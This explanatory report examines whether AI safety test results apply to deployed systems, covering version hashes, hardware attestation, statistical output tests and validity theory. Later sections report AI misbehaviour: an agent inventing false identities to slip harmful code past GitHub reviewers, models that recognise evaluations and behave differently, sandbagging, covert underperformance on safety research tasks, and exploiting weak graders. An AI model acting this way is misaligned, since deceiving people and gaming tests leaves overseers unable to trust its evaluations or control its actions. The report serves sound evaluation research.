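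The overlaps between names are more informative than the counts. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the August 2024 snapshot, or 94% of that snapshot's codes, and according to OpenAI's documentation, the alias pointed to that snapshot. The other two GPT-4o snapshots shared no codes with any other name. So the code seems to depend partly on the snapshot, and a customer who had collected one snapshot's codes over several weeks might well have noticed a switch to another snapshot.

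The gpt-4.1 alias shared 156 codes with its dated snapshot. Another 67 appeared only under the alias, and seven only under the snapshot. If both names had drawn equally often on the same pool, they should have had roughly equal numbers of unshared codes. The alias may therefore have reached some configurations that the snapshot did not, although differences in the timing of the batches could also have contributed.

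Customers won't be able to rely on even this much for long, because OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

### What providers let outsiders check

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves towards its users and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, change logs, retirement notices and safety reports. They applied it to nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21), and they put four separate questions to seven companies that host models, including Amazon, Microsoft and Replicate.

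The developers averaged 16.4 points out of a possible 37, from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. These totals mix a lot of things, and a long notice period before a model's retirement says nothing about whether a safety claim is bound. The individual items are more useful here:

| What the developer does | Developers |
|---|---|
| Puts a version or date in its model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
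| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently reaches | 2 of 9 |
| Names the evaluated snapshot in its safety report | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

The developers publish safety results, but mostly under a name that covers several systems. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but customers call snapshots with names like gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores. The system behind a chatbot is even harder to identify, because none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and a programming interface discloses which snapshot runs the chatbot.

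DeepSeek's deepseek-chat is the clearest case of an alias that stays the same while the model behind it changes. Over nineteen months, the model changed through ten releases. DeepSeek documented these in its public release notes, so by Abraham and Bucknall's definition they were not silent updates. A buyer can look up which model a deepseek-chat score belongs to, but only if the score is dated.

Anthropic is the only developer that names the evaluated snapshot, and Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, but some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is cautious because it makes the model look more dangerous. However, a reader can't attribute every number on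 the card to the model that customers use.

The zero in the last row of the table depends on a strict standard. Abraham and Bucknall looked for a way for outsiders to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind a response are the ones that were evaluated. They didn't count a model name in the response, because the provider only asserts it. On a more lenient reading, a customer who trusts Anthropic can match the system in use to the tested one by calling the snapshot named in Anthropic's report. The zero therefore means that outsiders have to take the match on trust. It isn't evidence that any provider serves something other than what it tested, and Abraham and Bucknall say that a low score doesn't indicate misconduct.

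One person scored all the companies. A co-author checked whether the cited evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so there is no measure of how often two raters would agree. It would be a mistake to read much into a gap of one or two points. The zero is better supported, because the researchers searched documentation and archived pages for counterexamples and recorded the near misses.

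A model's name is an even less reliable guide to the system in use when another company hosts the model. By default, Microsoft's Azure runs OpenAI's models with content filters that OpenAI's own interface doesn't have. Together AI and Groq both serve the same weights of the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't disclose the numerical precision it uses. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI publishes this setting.

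### Content hashes

The simplest remedy is to identify the system by a hash instead of a name. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that produces the same string.

Heron 3's developer could calculate a hash of its weights and settings, and Brae Labs could print it in the test report. A customer with a copy of the files could then calculate the hash again, which takes very little computing time. If the two hashes match, the customer's files are identical to the tested ones. The customer only has to trust Brae Labs to have tested the files that were hashed.

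Replicate, one of the hosts in the scorecard, already identifies each deployment by a content hash and keeps old versions available under their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall call this the strongest method they found for tying a name to a fixed version. They also write that an evaluator who has recorded the hash can later verify that the served model is bit-identical. That claim is too strong for a hosted model, because the customer sends a request containing the hash and receives only text, which doesn't prove which files produced it. The hashes do tie a claim to a fixed version as long as Replicate runs the files it says it runs.

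A hash also covers only the components that were hashed, so a developer that hashes the weights but not the input filter can replace the filter without changing the hash. Comparing hashes shows whether two versions are identical, but not how similar they are. A quantised copy of Heron 3 that answers almost every question the same way has a completely different hash, just as an unrelated model does.

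### Attestation from secure hardware

Attestation ties the hash to the answer, so a customer no longer has to trust the host's claim about which files it ran. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner can't tamper with unnoticed. NVIDIA builds this feature into recent graphics chips. The arrangement that Ristea and Mavroudis describe would work roughly as follows.

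1. The provider loads the weights and serving software into the sealed environment, and the hardware calculates a measurement of them, which works like a hash.
2. The environment holds a signing key. The hardware issues a report that links this key to the measurement.
3. The environment signs each answer with the key.
4. The customer checks the signature and the report, and compares the measurement with the one in the test report.

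If everything matches, the answer came from the tested configuration, or at least from the same version of every part inside the sealed environment. A provider can't pass the check by making a substitute model write like the original, because the check covers the software, not the text it produces.

The customer still has to trust the hardware manufacturer, and trust the provider to set the system up properly. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that attestation fails against a provider that controls the whole attestation infrastructure. The customer also needs to know which software and weights a measurement represents. Cai, Shi and colleagues conclude in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that this requires open-source serving software and some way to publish or check the hashes of the weights.

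Cai and colleagues measured how much the secure version slows a small model, Llama 3 8B, on one NVIDIA H100 chip. Handling one request at a time, it produced 99 tokens (pieces of text) per second, 15% fewer than the ordinary version's 117. With 64 simultaneous requests the loss was under 3%, although customers waited about 16% longer for the first token. The slowdown looks bearable for busy providers, who care mostly about total output, but the largest models need many chips working together and this test used one. Ristea and Mavroudis consider engineering and key management to be the larger expense.

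Attestation can show whether anything inside the sealed environment has changed, but not whether the change matters. This is also a problem if, as the fingerprint experiment suggests, a provider serves one snapshot through dozens of combinations of hardware and software, because each combination may have its own measurement. The provider would have to run fewer combinations, or somebody would have to decide which measurements count as the same system.

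### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The provider would first publish a commitment to its weights, a hash-like string that fixes the weights without disclosing them. For each answer, it would calculate a proof that applying the committed weights to the customer's request by the declared procedure gives that answer. The customer would check the proof with a public program, without seeing the weights.

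This removes the need to trust a chip maker. If the proof system is sound and the software has no errors, a provider that ran other weights can't produce a valid proof. The customer still needs Brae Labs to have tested the model behind the same commitment.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce the proofs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a system from 2022 that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by MobileNet, an image-recognition model small enough for phones. That figure is out of date, but in 2025 Cai and colleagues still described the overhead for large language models as substantial. A provider might be able to produce proofs for a few spot checks before it could produce them for every customer. But then it could use the committed weights for the spot checks and something cheaper for everybody else, unless it had to commit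 to all its answers before learning which ones the customer would check.

Like a hash, a proof shows nothing about what happens outside the calculation it covers. For example, a proof about the weights doesn't show whether the provider rewrote the customer's request before the model received it.

### Statistical tests on outputs

The remaining approach needs no help from the provider. An outsider sends the same prompts to two systems and checks whether the answers seem to come from the same source. One pair of answers isn't enough to tell, because sampling is normally partly random, so the tester has to compare many answers from each system. Statisticians call this a two-sample test.

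Gao and colleagues do this by counting how often two answers have the same character, or the same token, in the same position. Suppose we collect ten answers to one prompt from a reference copy of a model and ten from the provider. Two reference answers agree in 20 positions on average, two of the provider's answers agree in 22, and one of each agree in 15. The distance between the collections is:

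> (agreement within the reference) + (agreement within the provider's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two)

That gives 20 + 22 − 30 = 12. If both collections came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero. To find out whether 12 could be luck, we shuffle the twenty answers, deal them into two piles of ten, and calculate the distance between the piles. We repeat this a thousand times. If only eight of the thousand random deals give a distance of 12 or more, luck is a poor explanation. (The technical name for the distance is Maximum Mean Discrepancy.)

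Gao and colleagues tried the test on known changes to five open models, including several levels of quantisation and a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). They used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, the test typically caught about three changes in four (a median power of 77.4%). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit weights.

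The three researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, counting a service as faithful if its answers matched the released weights at either 16-bit or 32-bit precision. Eleven failed. Had all 31 been faithful, the false-alarm limits the researchers set would have led to fewer than one failure on average, so chance doesn't explain eleven. No audit cost more than a dollar. All of Perplexity's services failed, and the answers from one of them differed from the genuine Llama model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's would have. Together AI passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and the paper discloses this.

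A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why or whether they are worse. In the coding task, where Gao and colleagues could measure accuracy, the distance between the two sets of answers explained about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps. A pass is even weaker evidence, because it means only that the test detected no difference on these prompts at this sample size.

For Llama, the tester can download the weights and produce the reference answers independently. Only Heron 3's developer has that model's weights, so Brae Labs would have to save answers on the day of its safety test. The chain could then compare new answers with the saved ones. The comparison could show that something had changed by June, but not that the developer had been honest with Brae Labs in March.

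The chain can use the test result to update *q*. Suppose *q* starts at 0.7, as before, and the test catches 77% of substitutions and wrongly flags 5% of genuine matches. If the service passes, *q* rises to (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.23), or about 0.91. The probability that the assistant is safe rises from 0.79 to about 0.85, which is a good bargain for less than a dollar. If the chain runs the test every day, though, it should expect about 18 false alarms a year even if the system never changes.

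### Providers that try to pass the test

All of this assumes that the provider doesn't know or care about the test. Cai and colleagues asked what happens when a provider serves a cheaper model to save money and tries to avoid being caught.

The easiest way for a provider to replace the tested model is to quantise it. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish a full-precision model's answers from those of its quantised copy, and the classifiers did no better than chance, with accuracies from about 49% to 52%. In earlier work, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time. Asking a model what it is doesn't help either. Models usually name their family and developer, but they answered questions about their size or precision reliably less than 5% of the time, and a provider can put a false identity in the system prompt.

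Quantisation barely changed benchmark scores in most cases. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. When a substitution changes a score this little, the original score is still approximately correct for the substitute, but only for what that benchmark measures. The smaller Llama 3 8B fell from about 20% to 15% on a mathematics test when quantised, and none of these benchmarks measured whether the quantised copies still refused dangerous requests.

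Cai and colleagues also got much weaker results from the two-sample test than Gao and colleagues, who invented it. On smaller models, the test's power to detect quantisation stayed below 20%. The 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported is a median over several kinds of change, some of them easier to detect. They also mostly judged significance with a procedure that needs extra reference answers but can be more powerful. Those differences may explain the gap. A tester still shouldn't assume 77% power for a small model with mild quantisation.

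A provider can also send most requests to the genuine model and the rest to a substitute. When 20% of the answers came from the quantised model, Cai and colleagues found that the test did no better than its false-alarm rate. This is because the expected distance is proportional to the square of the substitute's share of the answers. At 20%, the distance is only 4% of what it would be under full substitution, and the tester needs roughly 25 times as many answers for the same power. At the prices Gao and colleagues paid, this would still cost less than $25, so a patient tester could probably catch a 20% mixture of clearly different models. A 1% mixture would take about 10,000 times as many answers as full substitution.

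Larger samples also reveal harmless differences. Cai and colleagues compared the outputs of several services with those of two small models they ran themselves, with the randomness turned off, and in 100 queries the outputs never matched exactly. They attribute this to the way graphics chips calculate and to differences between serving programs. A test sensitive enough to catch a 1% mixture would probably flag many honest providers too. With output tests, as with attestation, somebody has to decide how much difference is acceptable.

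Some providers return log-probabilities, which show how probable the model rated each token. Cai and colleagues found these a much stronger signal than text alone, although they vary somewhat with hardware and software. The tester needs a reference copy of the model, and the provider can stop returning log-probabilities. In March 2025 Anthropic's interface returned none. A test by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* (2025) summarises, does not need the provider's log-probabilities. It takes one answer per prompt from the provider and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then uses the local copy's probabilities to rank the provider's answer among the 100. If both come from the same model, every rank should be equally common. This works only for models whose weights the tester has.

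Researchers are extending output tests to "relays", businesses that resell access to other companies' models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) covers 16 models from ten families and tries to detect whether a relay has diverted any requests and to estimate what share.

The most damaging trick is for the provider to recognise the test. If the prompts are public, it can send those requests to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one. The power of the test then falls to its false-alarm rate, and the pharmacy chain's *q* stays at 0.7 however often the service passes. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest keeping a public set of prompts that anyone can use to repeat the check, and a private set that changes regularly. A provider that has adapted to the public prompts should look unchanged on those but different on the private ones. The private requests would also have to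 look like ordinary traffic and come from varied accounts and places.

Ristea and Mavroudis don't think outside tests can prove a model's identity if the provider is determined to hide it. They recommend attestation for regulators, because a provider may have reason to evade their decisions, and output tests for researchers who mainly want to know whether a model has changed since their last experiment. This division is sensible, but it leaves ordinary buyers with output tests, the weaker method, unless regulators or large customers persuade providers to offer attestation.

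Buyers may not have permission to use the weaker method either. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of service of six of the nine developers ban benchmarking, or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage on the scorecard when inapplicable questions were excluded, forbids benchmarking outright. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports at the time mentioned benchmarking among the reasons. Besides proposing triggers for when a provider must disclose a change, Abraham and Bucknall want the law to protect good-faith testing by auditors and researchers.

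## Does a result hold when the same model is used in a different setting?

Suppose the pharmacy chain knows that the assistant on its website is the configuration Brae Labs tested, so *q* is 1. Brae Labs tested Heron 3 with one self-contained question at a time, but the chain's customers won't use it that way. People who design school exams and psychological tests have thought for decades about how far a test result applies to a different use.

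### Validity belongs to a use of the score

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, held that validity belongs to a proposed interpretation and use of test scores, not to the test itself, as Reynolds (2026) summarises in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. A vocabulary test can be a sound measure of what a pupil learned this term but a poor way to choose translators, even though the scores are the same.

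Messick treated validity as a judgement that draws on many kinds of evidence, including how people arrive at their answers and what happens when somebody acts on the scores. Kane's contribution was more procedural. He wanted anyone who relies on a score to write out every step from the score to the conclusion, with its assumptions, and to support each step. A more ambitious conclusion needs more support. For the pharmacy chain, the steps might be:

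1. Heron 3 really gave 388 safe answers to 400 questions.
2. It would do about as well on other single questions of the same kind.
3. It would do about as well when customers raise the subject in conversation.
4. An assistant with that record is safe enough for the website.

Brae Labs supported the first step by having its pharmacists check a sample of the marks. If the 400 questions are a random sample of such requests, they also support the second step, with a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points. The test provides no evidence about the third step, and the fourth depends on how much harm the chain is willing to accept.

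The gap at the third step is an instance of a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green equally as well as the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue". A thing is grue if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. The two hypotheses predict different colors for an emerald first examined after that date, so the observations so far can't settle which to believe on their own.

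Reynolds points out that benchmark results have rival descriptions that people actually use, unlike the strange word "grue." A model that answers a set of legal questions correctly may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when somebody supplies the relevant text, or at spotting patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit the scored answers, but they lead to different predictions about how well the model would handle a lawyer's request to find the current law and write a memo with citations.

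Heron 3 may reliably refuse excessive doses, or it may reliably refuse them only when the request is one blunt question in English. A larger test of the same kind won't show which is true, because Heron 3 should succeed on it either way. The chain will learn more from fifty conversations in which a customer argues with a refusal than from another 4,000 single questions.

Reynolds asks evaluators to state which unseen cases they are extending a result to, and to look for evidence about the differences that could make the extension fail. He doesn't rely on any single criterion, including Goodman's preference for descriptions that have served well in past predictions.

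### When two sound studies don't combine

The case for using an AI system usually rests on several studies by different people. A developer publishes a benchmark score, and a customer measures how well its staff catch the system's mistakes. Reynolds's main claim is that two well-supported inferences don't automatically give a well-supported chain:

> Warr(*C*₁) and Warr(*C*₂) together do not imply Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

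Warr(*C*) means there is enough evidence for the inference *C*, given its intended use. *C*₂ ∘ *C*₁ means drawing the inference *C*₁ and then using its conclusion as the starting point for *C*₂.

Reynolds checks a chain of inferences by describing the start and end of each one in terms of five things: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. These largely match *s*, *P*, *C* and *t* in the sentence that fits every credential, except that he separates the cases from the conditions and leaves out the evaluator. All five should match where one inference ends and the next begins, or somebody should supply evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

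His first example fails this check. A model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant text. In another study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from an application that searches a database. If the application overlooks a decisive case on 20% of requests, a fifth of the reviewed memos could have a serious defect even though both figures are right. The benchmark didn't test searching, and the lawyers were looking for invented citations.

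Matching descriptions are not enough either. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 draft memos, and the same reviewers check them all. The system with the higher benchmark score produces 20 defective drafts, and the other produces 80. Reviewers catch 90 of the 100 defective drafts, a catch rate of 90% across both systems.

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts | 20 | 80 |
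| Expected after review, at a 90% catch rate | 2 | 8 |
| Caught by reviewers | 12 | 78 |
| Actual defects after review | 8 | 2 |

The higher-scoring system's errors are mostly omitted cases, which are hard to notice, while the lower-scoring system mostly invents citations, which any reviewer can look up. The higher-scoring system is therefore worse after review, and anyone who chose by multiplying the two averages would choose wrongly, even though both averages are correct. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one Reynolds describes. In his notation, the calculation needs the probability of a final defect given both the draft's defects and the benchmark score, but the review study provides the probability given the draft's defects alone. The study's figure is a safe substitute if the benchmark score adds no information about how well review will work once the draft's defects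 are known.

One objection is that Kane had already covered this, because his method requires a complete argument with support for every assumption, including the assumption that review works equally well on both systems. Reynolds accepts that Kane's framework has room for it, but replies that when Kane says a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, he assumes that the links form a chain. With AI systems, different organisations produce the evidence separately and somebody assembles it later, so the connections between the pieces can easily go unstudied.

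In his reply, Reynolds concedes most of the theoretical points and acknowledges that he is offering a procedure for use within Kane's approach. Comparing five fields would expose the mismatch in the first example even to someone with no knowledge of law, but it would expose the problem in the table, where every field matches, only to someone who already suspected that different systems make different kinds of mistakes.

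### A law firm tests its own assistant

Reynolds illustrates his method with an invented case and made-up results. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for its model. An Ontario employment law firm is considering an application, built on that model, that searches the firm's legal database and drafts one-page memos for a lawyer to review. The firm wants to use it for two kinds of question: whether a dismissal clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee is due.

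The firm freezes the application and takes 200 past requests of each kind, one per client file. Before seeing any output, two lawyers list the authorities each memo must cite. The application then writes each memo twice, once normally and once with irrelevant but similar-looking cases placed near the top of its search results. Scorers count the defective memos before and after review. The firm will accept a defect rate of up to 3% after review, but it decides in advance not to use the application for any kind of request where even one citation's source can't be found.

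| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on final defect rate | Dead citations left | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal clause, normal | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | at most 2.35% | 0 | supported |
| Dismissal clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | at most 3.11% | 0 | unresolved |
| Notice period, normal | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | at least 5.90% | 2 | defeated |
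| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | at least 8.41% | 3 | defeated |

The firm can use the application for ordinary questions about dismissal clauses. It can't infer that the application will work as well for notice periods, even though both are employment law and the same people review the memos. Review cut the number of defective memos by 97% for dismissal clauses (38 to 1) but by only 65% for notice periods (52 to 18). From the combined figure of 79% alone, the firm would have underestimated the effect of review on dismissal clauses and overestimated it on notice periods.

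The firm also can't yet reach a verdict on a later version of the application or its database, because it hasn't observed one. Finding no dead citations in 200 memos doesn't show that the rate is zero. If 1.5% of memos had one, the firm would still have about a 5% chance of finding none.

None of this confirms the developer's benchmark, because the firm tested only one application, and a single score can't show whether higher scores go with fewer defects. The firm would have to test several systems on the same requests to find that out. Direct evidence from the firm's own work makes the benchmark unnecessary for this decision, a relation Reynolds calls "replacement." The score may still have helped the firm choose which application to try.

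Replacing a result takes more work than reading a leaderboard. Reynolds describes the design as deliberately demanding, and it still leaves one of the four uses undecided by 0.11 percentage points. A pharmacy chain could run a smaller test. If its pharmacists marked 200 randomly chosen conversations from a trial and found no unsafe answers, the same kind of bound would put the rate of unsafe answers below about 1.5% for conversations like those.

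### How far results move in practice

A model's score can change a lot when only the harness changes. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve in full. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the benchmark, reports two scores for the model, both dated 3 September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every provider's models. It scored 99.9% with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task.

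Both scores are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, so that score is the better one for comparing Astra with a competitor. The 99.9% is more relevant to a customer who plans to run Astra with OpenAI's own context management. Quoting 99.9% for "GPT-6 Astra" against another company's score on the Standard harness compares a model and its supporting software with a model that had no such help.

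An overall score can also stay nearly the same while results on individual questions change considerably. Reynolds reports results from Zhang and colleagues (2026), who added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores with and without it. Across 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark, the median change in the overall score was under 0.7 percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. When the average change per question was calculated for each pairing, ignoring direction, the median was nearly 7 points. The pairings share models and questions, so their results are not independent. Still, a buyer whose customers mostly ask the kind of question that got worse could not tell this from the overall score.

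Claims about a component can fail badly once it is part of a product. Several sellers of legal research tools connected language models to databases of real cases and advertised the result as free of hallucinations (statements that a model makes up or that its sources don't support). One promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose work Reynolds describes, found no evidence for these claims. In their own preregistered test, tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries, and the Thomson Reuters tool gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

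The sellers had inferred that the answers were reliable because the database was. Searching a reliable database gives a model better material, but the model can still misread a case or cite it for something it doesn't establish. The 17% rate applies to those products at the time of the test and to the researchers' own queries, so the Ontario firm could treat it as a reason to look for the same fault in its own application, but not as an estimate of how often the fault would occur there.

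The largest drop in this group appeared when ordinary people used the models. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 participants descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source they liked.

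| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

Participants with a model did no better than the control group on either measure. The models had the medical knowledge, since they named a relevant condition almost every time when they received the whole description. But participants had to decide what to tell the model and which parts of its reply to believe. Neither standard medical benchmarks nor conversations with simulated patients predicted these failures.

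All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current assistant. They are still a reason for the pharmacy chain to run its trial with real customers, because a trial with invented ones might have missed the problem.

### Safeguards belong to the setting

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. A mathematics score for one should hold for the other unless a safeguard interferes, but the share of dangerous requests that succeed may not, because safeguards are meant to change it. Whether "the model" is safe therefore depends on which of the two the buyer is getting.

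Evaluators often switch off safeguards. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, both companies relaxed the external safeguards, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*. They wanted to know how often the models themselves would misbehave, and a filter that blocked the misbehaviour would have kept them from seeing it.

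The same practice caused a dispute in August 2026, after tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines advanced models. According to the Turkish news site TRT Haber, an agent running an Anthropic model tried to add harmful code to a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. To get past the human reviewers, the agent studied real people's profiles, created false identities and sent messages asking for approval. The reviewers noticed and stopped it. AISI said nobody had instructed the agent to do any of this, and reported unprecedented levels of autonomy and deception in Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's Sol.

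Anthropic answered that the test settings did not reflect its standard production models and that AISI had turned off the normal safeguards. OpenAI also said that the conditions did not represent everyday use. AISI replied that testing models with safeguards off and with open internet access is routine, and agreed that the incidents happened under very particular conditions.

The companies are right that the result doesn't estimate what their customers will see. AISI was testing how the model behaves without safeguards, which matters if they fail or someone finds a way round them. A regulator who wants to know how much depends on the safeguards needs this kind of test. By the same reasoning, a good result with every safeguard switched on shows little about how the model would behave without them.

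Only a test of a model and its safeguard together can show how often harmful requests get past both. Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests, and the model alone complies with 20% of them. If the two failures were independent, 1% of harmful requests would succeed (5% × 20%). But the requests that get past the filter are likely to be the well-disguised ones, and a disguise that works on the filter may also work on the model. If the model complies with 80% of the requests that reach it, the true figure is 4%.

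### When the model recognises the test

A tester could copy every detail of the deployed system and still get an unrepresentative result if the model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Sometimes it is explicit in the model's written reasoning, and sometimes it shows only in the model's internal activity, which researchers need special tools to read.

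OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists some of the clues that a model is being evaluated, such as inconsistent replies from tools and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. More capable models are better at noticing these clues. OpenAI had already written in March 2026 that models' awareness of being evaluated had influenced the results of alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

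Models may behave better when they recognise a test, as drivers do near a speed camera. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says that some of the company's models changed their behaviour in some scenarios when they recognised an evaluation, and that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. The report also warns of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could. A model might hide a dangerous ability because a person told it to, or to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. In these cases, good behaviour on a safety test and a low score on a test of dangerous abilities would be falsely reassuring.

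OpenAI's researchers found an error in the other direction. Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety evaluation and in comparable decisions during real use. The evaluation tested whether a model working on a long task would respect a warning it came across. The real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports these details.

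All six models respected warnings less often in the evaluation than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Their written reasoning included references to being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

Success seemed to depend on what the model inferred the evaluation was for. When it correctly inferred that the evaluation was about respecting warnings, 61.3% of attempts succeeded. When it inferred that the evaluation was about resisting prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model will read), only 22.8% did. The overall success rate was 46.1%. A plausible explanation is that a model looking for injected instructions mistakes the warning for one and ignores it, which would be the right response to an injection but counts as a failure here.

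We can't tell from those percentages alone whether the wrong inference caused the failures, because some scenarios may be more confusing and lead models both to misjudge the purpose and to miss the warning. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what the models were told. When they stated only that the agent was being evaluated, its performance did not change significantly. Success rose substantially when they stated the correct purpose and fell substantially when they stated a wrong one. This is better evidence of a causal effect, at least within the evaluation.

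The comparison with real use is less certain. According to Infobae, the researchers acknowledge that they could only approximately match the evaluation cases to real ones, and that six models are a small sample. If the real warnings were clearer or easier to obey, some of the gap would not be due to models recognising a test. All six models and the real cases also came from the company that ran the study.

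Messick and Kane's principle applies to this evaluation. The score is a poor estimate of how often a model will respect warnings in real use, and no fixed correction would repair it, because the gap between the two differs by up to 27 points between models. A score of 50% could correspond to anything from about 60% to 87% in production. The score is more useful for ranking models, since OpenAI reports that models with higher scores also tended to do better in real use. But the differences in the gap are large enough to reverse a narrow lead.

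In an informal experiment, a model behaved more honestly when told it was being tested, as people had originally expected. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one line was added at the start: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made almost no difference to Fable 5.1.

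The extra line mentioned agent behaviour, which hinted at the test's purpose. That makes it closer to OpenAI's experiment with stated purposes, and may explain the apparent conflict with the finding that merely announcing an evaluation changes nothing. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and chose the wording that looked most telling in earlier tests. On peralice's own unfinished benchmark of such traps, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task that was not built as a trap, and peralice's impression was that the two models exploit weak graders about equally often. If that is right, Fable 5.2's low cheating rate on the benchmark reflects its skill at recognising traps and would be a poor guide to its honesty at work.

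The description of a task can also affect how well a model does it. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, presenting some as safety research and others as AI capabilities work. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the model met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. In the research sessions where OpenAI's staff first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do less.

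That looks like the sandbagging Anthropic warned about, but the motive is unclear. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model finds such tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Whatever the motive, a test that presents its tasks as safety research could understate what Astra can do by more than a third.

Developers could help by publishing the effect of evaluation awareness alongside its frequency. In Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, a judging model was used to flag 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit as cases where recognising a test had shaped a real choice, based on Mythos's internal activity. But another LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), objects that the report offers little or no estimate of how behaviour changed, or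 even in which direction. Without that estimate, readers have reason to trust the audit less but can't tell whether to expect better or worse behaviour in use.

### Testing closer to real use

One response is to make tests from real work. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them from the same point. For tasks that involve tools, a second model imitates the tools' replies, using recorded ones as a guide. OpenAI's June 2026 paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that models suspected they were being tested about as rarely in these simulations as in production, but more often in traditional evaluations.

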